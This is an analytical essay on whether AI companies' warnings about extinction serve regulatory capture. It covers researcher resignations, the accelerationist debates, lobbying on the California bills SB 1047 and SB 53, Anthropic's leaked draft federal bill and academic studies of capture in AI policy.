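A company that tells the public its product might kill everyone gives customers a reason to stay away, legislators a reason to ban the product and good engineers a reason to work elsewhere. If it wanted only a barrier against rivals, it could ask for one in the name of consumer protection or national security, without mentioning extinction. The response to Amodei's September essay shows how such warnings can hurt the companies. Within weeks, consumers had sued them for collusion, and the Trump administration had accused them of trying to shut out competitors.

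This is the weakest of Alexander's three arguments, though. Executives sometimes adopt bad strategies, and supporting regulation of a dangerous product is not always a bad one. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, backed the 2009 law that gave the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco, while smaller rivals complained that the law would lock in its lead. Warnings can also work as advertising. Alexander rejects the theory that an AI clever enough to kill all humans must be clever enough for office work, but a company could gain a little from that impression without planning to.

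### Resignations

Some people have been willing to give up money to warn about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to disparage the company, which, by Alexander's account, could have cost him $2 million in equity. He later started a non-profit that warns about AI, and he puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80 percent.

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in equity. Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, reported Coxon's warning that the industry had not absorbed the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quotes part of his announcement, in which he wrote "This is not a marketing stunt" and said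 that many executives speak more mildly to the press than they do in private. If he is right, these executives understate their fear in public, whereas someone using fear to sell regulation would exaggerate it. Coxon did not name the executives, so outsiders have only his word for this.

Others who had already left the companies joined in. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded a non-profit that works on AI alignment. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". In October Bengio urged people who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. An ally of those companies would be unlikely to urge their researchers to leave, and Bengio risked losing any influence he had with their leaders.

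Resignations are good evidence about the people who resign but much weaker evidence about the executives who stay, and Coxon's complaint was that OpenAI and Anthropic were not acting responsibly. Fame and donations can also make up for some of a former employee's lost shares, although few people would count on that when giving up millions.

*What just happened?*, an essay from within the safety community, complains of the community's "lack of criticism of AGI companies until recently" and its reluctance to object when people misused its arguments. Some members now say that policy work at an AI company is simply corporate lobbying and deserves the same suspicion. These criticisms partly concede the accelerationists' point, since campaigners who never criticise a company can help it without meaning to.

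### Sincerity and its limits

Even if Alexander is right on every point, he has refuted only the claim about motives. In Yandle's theory, the Baptists are sincere and the bootleggers still profit. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) makes a claim about effects, arguing that fear of superintelligence is driving decisions that leave AI less transparent and more consolidated. That argument doesn't depend on anyone lying. Supporters of regulation can share part of the worry. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls President Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

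A sincere warning can still be wrong. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, accepts that the researchers who warn of extinction are sincere and that their alarm is more than marketing, but he sees no reason to believe them. He writes that practically the whole AI safety community also belongs to the rationalist community, which grew up around Yudkowsky's writings on how to reason well. If so, a hundred worried researchers may represent far fewer than a hundred independent judgements. Grace's survey is the best answer to this objection, since most of its respondents had no special interest in the subject.

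### The accusers' interests

Safety advocates can question their accusers' motives in return. Safety rules could raise costs for the start-ups that Andreessen's firm funds and restrict the open-weight models of Meta, where he was a director. A slowdown would presumably reduce demand for the chips that Verdon's company designs. The two sides met on a podcast from Andreessen's firm, a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, and the programme notes ended by referring listeners to a list of the firm's investments.

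The financial interests of people on either side don't show whether advanced AI is dangerous. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5 percent chance that it is, or odds of 1 to 19. By Bayes' rule, the listener should multiply those odds by how many times likelier a statement is if the danger is real than if it isn't. If an executive would warn of danger in either case because warnings are profitable, the multiplier is 1 and the estimate stays at 5 percent. The same is true of an investor who would deny the danger in either case. A speaker's financial interest is therefore a reason to ignore the statement, but not to believe the opposite.

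A statement deserves more weight when the speaker gives something up to make it. If a researcher were three times as likely to resign in protest when the danger was real as when it was not, one resignation would raise the odds that the danger is real from 1 to 19 to 3 to 19, or about 14 percent. The factor of three is illustrative, and Karpf would put it close to 1 because he thinks researchers in this community would be frightened anyway. A second resignation by someone from the same circle would add less than the first. Past a certain point, the listener learns more from tests of what AI systems do than from who owns shares in which companies.

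### Who is a "decel"?

A "decel" is literally someone who wants AI to develop more slowly, but accelerationists apply the word to people who want very different things. A company can obey California's transparency law, SB 53, without delaying the training of its next model. The tests in Amodei's June 2026 proposal would delay a model that passed and block one that failed. In his September essay, he asked for an actual slowdown. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* goes further and argues that avoiding extinction requires halting the race, through coordination that covers every relevant company and government.

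"Decel" is a rude but fair description of someone who supports a slowdown or a halt, though it poorly describes someone who wants disclosure, such as Dean Ball, who backed SB 53 despite his worries about capture. The people given the label also disagree with one another, and some have criticised the bill that Anthropic drafted.

The label "decel" may also now fit a large part of the profession. In Grace's 2023 survey, researchers disagreed about whether faster or slower progress over the next five years would be best for humanity. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a different survey, in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so they don't measure a trend, but they show that support for a slowdown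 extends well beyond a few campaigners and chief executives.

### Verdon's debates with Leahy and Buterin

Verdon has debated two people who take the danger seriously. One was Connor Leahy, the head of the AI safety company Conjecture, whom he debated in 2024. Leahy was a much firmer advocate of restrictions than Amodei was at the time. As Leahy remarked, he and Verdon had similar views of the world, but they disagreed about competition. Leahy argued that a society has to limit competition and that the state's monopoly on force ultimately enforces those limits. During the debate, Verdon said this was an unfortunate way to put it but did not seem alarmed. Afterwards, on Twitter, he treated the passage as a call for violence.

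Leahy's description applies to all law, including the law Verdon prefers. A court can make a company pay for the harm it does, as Verdon wants, only because the state will enforce the judgment. Both men therefore rely on state power but disagree about when to use it. Liability comes after the harm, when a court knows what happened and no official has had to guess. That is an advantage for most products, but liability would be useless after a disaster that left no courts or claimants, so the choice between liability and regulation in advance depends heavily on how likely such a disaster is.

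Vitalik Buterin, who founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is harder to classify as an accelerationist or a decel. He calls his position d/acc, where the "d" stands mainly for "defensive" and "decentralised". He wants technology to advance, but with more care about which technologies are developed and who controls them. According to a16z crypto's summary of his debate with Verdon, this care is meant to prevent concentration of power and loss of control. Verdon also fears concentration of power but largely dismisses the fear of losing control. The two also discussed open-source software, open hardware and AI that runs on people's own machines, all of which could keep power dispersed.

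Verdon would counter concentrated power by speeding up development and keeping the state out. That works only if speed spreads power, and, as Lex Fridman suggested to him, acceleration could just as easily leave one company far ahead. Buterin would steer development toward defensive technologies, but somebody has to decide which technologies count as defensive, and that person gains some of the power Buterin wants to disperse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* puts Buterin's estimate of the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent, the bottom of Amodei's range.

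## What companies lobbied for and whom the rules would burden

Most large AI companies opposed strict safety bills, which counts against the claim that they wanted safety rules as a barrier to competitors. Anthropic is the main exception, though its record is mixed.

### The EU AI Act, SB 1047 and SB 53

OpenAI was resisting strict rules before Altman asked the Senate to license AI developers. In September 2022 it sent European officials a white paper on the AI Act, a European Union law then in draft that places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its general-purpose language model, was not high-risk in itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. TIME magazine obtained the paper through a freedom-of-information request and reported on it in June 2023. About a week after his Senate testimony, Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if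 it could not comply with the Act, though he withdrew the threat within days.

A company can want licences for powerful future systems and light rules for the product it already sells without contradicting itself. A better test came in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill by the California state senator Scott Wiener that targeted those future systems. It covered models whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the model down. The state's attorney general could have sued them. The bill did not require a licence, but its audits and safety standards resembled what Altman had requested.

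OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in an August 2024 letter to Wiener, arguing that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should regulate frontier models (the most capable ones) instead. Google and Meta also wrote against the bill. Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm most associated with the capture charge, campaigned against it too, which put the firm on the same side as three of the incumbents it accuses. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was still trying to catch up with OpenAI, supported the bill.

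Anthropic first asked Wiener to weaken SB 1047, in particular by dropping penalties that could apply before any harm had occurred. After he amended it, the company told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", without endorsing it. Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. Accelerationists had the opposite concern, that the bill would crush small developers.

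In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed Wiener's next attempt, the transparency law SB 53. Anthropic said the law would formalise practices that it and other leading developers already followed, so it gave up little by supporting the law. A month earlier, OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. OpenAI's request fits the capture theory better than its opposition to SB 1047 does, because it would have reduced the burden on companies large enough to have signed such agreements, but it sought relief from a safety law rather than a stricter one.

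### State laws and political spending

Companies that wanted strict rules would also have little reason to ask the federal government to override them. In March 2025 OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz each asked the White House to support a federal law that would override state AI laws, known as preemption. The House then passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Amodei publicly opposed the ban as too blunt, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

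The policy analyst Anton Leicht calls a ban of this kind "empty" preemption, because no federal rules would replace the state laws. Leicht, who has some sympathy with the accelerationists' aims, argued in *Failing the Future* in April 2026 that they were stalling and would have no say in the stricter laws that eventually came.

The capture charge nonetheless became an argument for preemption. According to *Here's the Draft Trump Executive Order on AI*, a leaked draft order blamed laws such as California's SB 53 on "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy". The order was meant to override those laws, as OpenAI and Google had requested. Most of the largest companies were trying to escape SB 53, which makes it less likely that the law was the result of regulatory capture.

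Both sides have also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums), launched in August 2025 to back candidates who oppose strict AI rules. Its early supporters included Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Joe Lonsdale, who later warned of an AI oligopoly. It said it raised $125 million in 2025. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a non-profit that favours regulation. These figures predate most of the 2026 midterm campaign and are not final totals.

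One of Leading the Future's first targets was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had written New York's AI safety law. Leicht thought the attacks had raised Bores's profile and brought him donations, though he warned that safety advocates had reason to exaggerate this. Public First Action supported Wiener, who won a seat in Congress in November. Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026) reports that the group spent more than $3 million on his campaign. Wiener's opponents criticised the spending, and he replied that the group had backed him because he was the first American lawmaker to introduce and pass AI regulation.

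Anthropic's donation is some of the best evidence for the accelerationists' case, because a leading AI company helped fund a group that backed the author of a law Anthropic had endorsed. But Brockman, the president of a larger company, supported the other side. The incumbents do not have a common policy on regulation, and the most consistent demand from OpenAI and Google has been for fewer state rules.

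### Thresholds and the cost of compliance

A company's support for a law doesn't show whom the law would burden. A hypothetical safety law that cost every company it covered $2 million a year would take 20 percent of revenue from a company with annual revenue of $10 million and 0.02 percent from one with $10 billion. If the law exempted companies with revenue below $500 million, the small company would pay nothing, and the heaviest burden would be 0.4 percent of revenue, for a company at the limit.

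SB 53 partly exempts smaller companies. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report when it releases the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a detailed plan for managing catastrophic risks. A start-up that trains only smaller models has no duties under these rules. New York and Illinois have since passed their own frontier AI laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares them with California's. All three laws deal mainly with transparency, safety plans and incident reports.

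Accelerationists can rightly reply that a legislature could vote to lower a threshold once the law exists. A threshold based on computing power can also come to cover more firms without a vote. Dean Ball, who would later support SB 53, argued in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that today's frontier threshold will eventually cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply, because the frontier keeps moving.

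A rough calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a developer rents chips at $2 an hour and each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. If the price of computing falls by 90%, the same training costs $14 million, which many start-ups could afford. SB 1047 would have excluded the $14 million model because it covered only models that also cost more than $100 million to train. SB 53 imposes its heaviest duties only on developers with revenue above a set limit.

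Computing power can also be a poor guide to what a model can do. Ball noted that many thresholds would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from extra training after the main run. He would regulate companies rather than individual models. This would make it easier to exempt small firms, but could leave a dangerous model from a small firm outside the law.

Open-weight models are harder to protect with a revenue limit. Ball points out that anyone with the weights can remove a model's safeguards. If a law held a large company such as Meta responsible for what others did with its models, and Meta stopped publishing them, smaller firms that build on those models would lose them even if the law exempted those firms. Wiener partly met this objection in SB 1047 by limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled. But developers still had to take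 reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, and it was unclear what that would require of someone who had given the model away.

In July 2026, David Sacks accused Anthropic of not wanting competition from open models and described the danger to their users. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports that he said labelling Chinese open models as products of intellectual property theft would put "a dagger through the heart" of American open-source development. He named two American companies, Thinking Machines and Cursor, that had built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. He was objecting to accusations of theft, not a safety law, but a safety law that deterred people from publishing or using open models would hurt the same companies. This argument is the best version of the effect claim because exempting small firms would not fully answer it.

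### Anthropic's draft federal bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Outsiders could then compare Amodei's public proposals with his company's legal wording. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.

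Under the draft of Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model, and no other agency or official could suspend one, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The draft would also override some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, while leaving laws on child safety and civil rights in place.

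Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check developers and their models. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that developers could pay their own evaluators if the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of the listed kinds would have 72 hours to report it.

Safety advocates were furious and compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had introduced in July. That bill grew out of a 269-page discussion draft that would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, had called the discussion draft the best federal safety framework yet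 proposed but thought its preemption made it harmful overall. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), he wanted Congress to fix it rather than drop it.

Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic's version was even weaker. It had no standards or licences for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Bullock predicted that they would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. A court deciding whether to block a model would have to consider the harm to its developer and users. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of *not* blocking it. The draft gave the Commerce Department no power to set or update safety standards, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. Hashim credited it with good provisions on company security, escaped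 models and automated AI research.

Critics outside the safety movement also objected. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports complaints that the proposal was autocratic and let technology companies decide how many deaths were acceptable. Sacks objected to the draft's scope. It treated models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier systems, one-tenth of California's threshold. In a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said some of the ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, but that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

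He returned to the point on 30 November, putting the leading models at roughly 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Developers rarely publish such figures, so his estimate is uncertain. But on the assumptions used above, 10²⁵ operations cost only about $14 million, and a start-up could reach that without being near the frontier. The text of the draft therefore supports the effect claim on this point.

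Sacks's and Bullock's objections conflict, though. If evaluators compete to sell cheap, undemanding audits, the law will do little for safety, but it will not bankrupt many start-ups. Strict evaluators would protect the public better but cost small developers more. A higher threshold or a revenue exemption would ease that trade-off, and safety advocates could accept either without giving up anything they want from the largest companies.

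Anthropic initially defended the whole draft. A spokesperson said it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" and represented proposals the company had advocated since June. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and disputes a longer explanation that Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, gave after the criticism. Cimino said the company had put its ideas into legal language because policymakers wanted to see them as a bill. He also said the thresholds for blocking a model came from California law and the court's role was meant to prevent abuse of a substantial power. He promised to revise the wording on preemption so that states kept more authority, including over standards for evaluators.

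Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI risk, replied that a dangerous model must be stopped before it is argued about, because some mistakes cannot be undone. He thought the draft put Anthropic's business interests first. Hashim also saw the draft as the work of a company trying to protect itself after the executive branch had targeted it.

In December Amodei said he had not read the draft himself. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), he said his team had gone beyond its task by writing a complete text and that the preemption language was too broad, but that the company's position had not changed. This fits poorly with the spokesperson's first statement. The staff may have misjudged what Amodei wanted, but a company that presents itself as the champion of AI safety should know what it is asking Congress to pass.

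The draft does show a company pursuing its own interests in the name of safety, but the most visible of those interests is protection from the government. Verdon fears that incumbents and the state will hold AI power together. Anthropic proposed making the state prove its case in court before it could act against a model, which weakens the state-control claim as applied to this bill. Its plans were not obviously popular with the government either. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic when Amodei renewed his appeal.

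### Research on capture in AI policy

Regulatory capture can produce weak rules as well as strict ones. An industry that dominates its regulator may prefer no inspections to inspections that only it can afford. The scholars Daniel Carpenter and David Moss call capture that weakens regulation "corrosive capture", to distinguish it from the barriers to entry that Stigler described. OpenAI's lobbying in Europe and the blocking provisions in Anthropic's draft look more like corrosive capture than an attempt to keep rivals out.

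For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry influences American policy. The experts were mainly concerned that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that overemphasised some goals. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems policymakers discuss, 13 mentioned direct advocacy, and ten mentioned the capture of academic research, for example through funding. The experts identified plausible routes of influence, but the interviews cannot show how often companies succeed.

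Companies could still use talk of extinction to set the agenda, since they might prefer legislators to debate a distant catastrophe instead of their present use of copyrighted work or personal data. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), by Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge, makes the related argument that companies can use safety evaluations and alignment techniques (methods of making a model behave as intended) to steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. Like the accelerationists, Yew and Judge suspect that "AI safety" serves the companies. But they think it does so by keeping binding rules away, which is the opposite of the outcome Verdon and Andreessen object to.

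Some academic work is closer to the accelerationists' position. The philosopher Thomas Metcalf argues in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) that capture is a serious risk for AI safety regulation. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) uses historical examples from the printing press to ChatGPT to argue that new technologies provoke wonder, then fear, then laws that entrench incumbents. He draws on Olson to argue that large technology companies will shape such laws. He would rely on general rules that courts already apply, such as liability for harm. Both works give reasons to expect capture, but neither measures it in AI law.

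Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested one way regulatory capture might happen. If companies know far more about AI than regulators do, they could overwhelm agencies with technical evidence that others cannot match. The researchers collected comments on 40 federal requests for information and proposed rules about AI. They removed short, duplicate and mass-campaign submissions, which left 2,664 comments, and used a language model to extract the sources each one cited.

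Universities, government bodies and civil society organisations cited significantly more research and legal sources than businesses did in comments of equal length. All groups cited their own work, but a few organisations made more than half of these self-citations. The researchers found little support for the idea that companies can capture regulators solely through the information they supply in public comments.

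The study measured what commenters supplied, not whether it influenced agencies. Tran and colleagues note that earlier research found well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules. A company may also need fewer citations when it can speak to officials directly. Anthropic, for example, gave its draft bill privately to a few congressional offices, so a study of public comments to federal agencies would not have included it.
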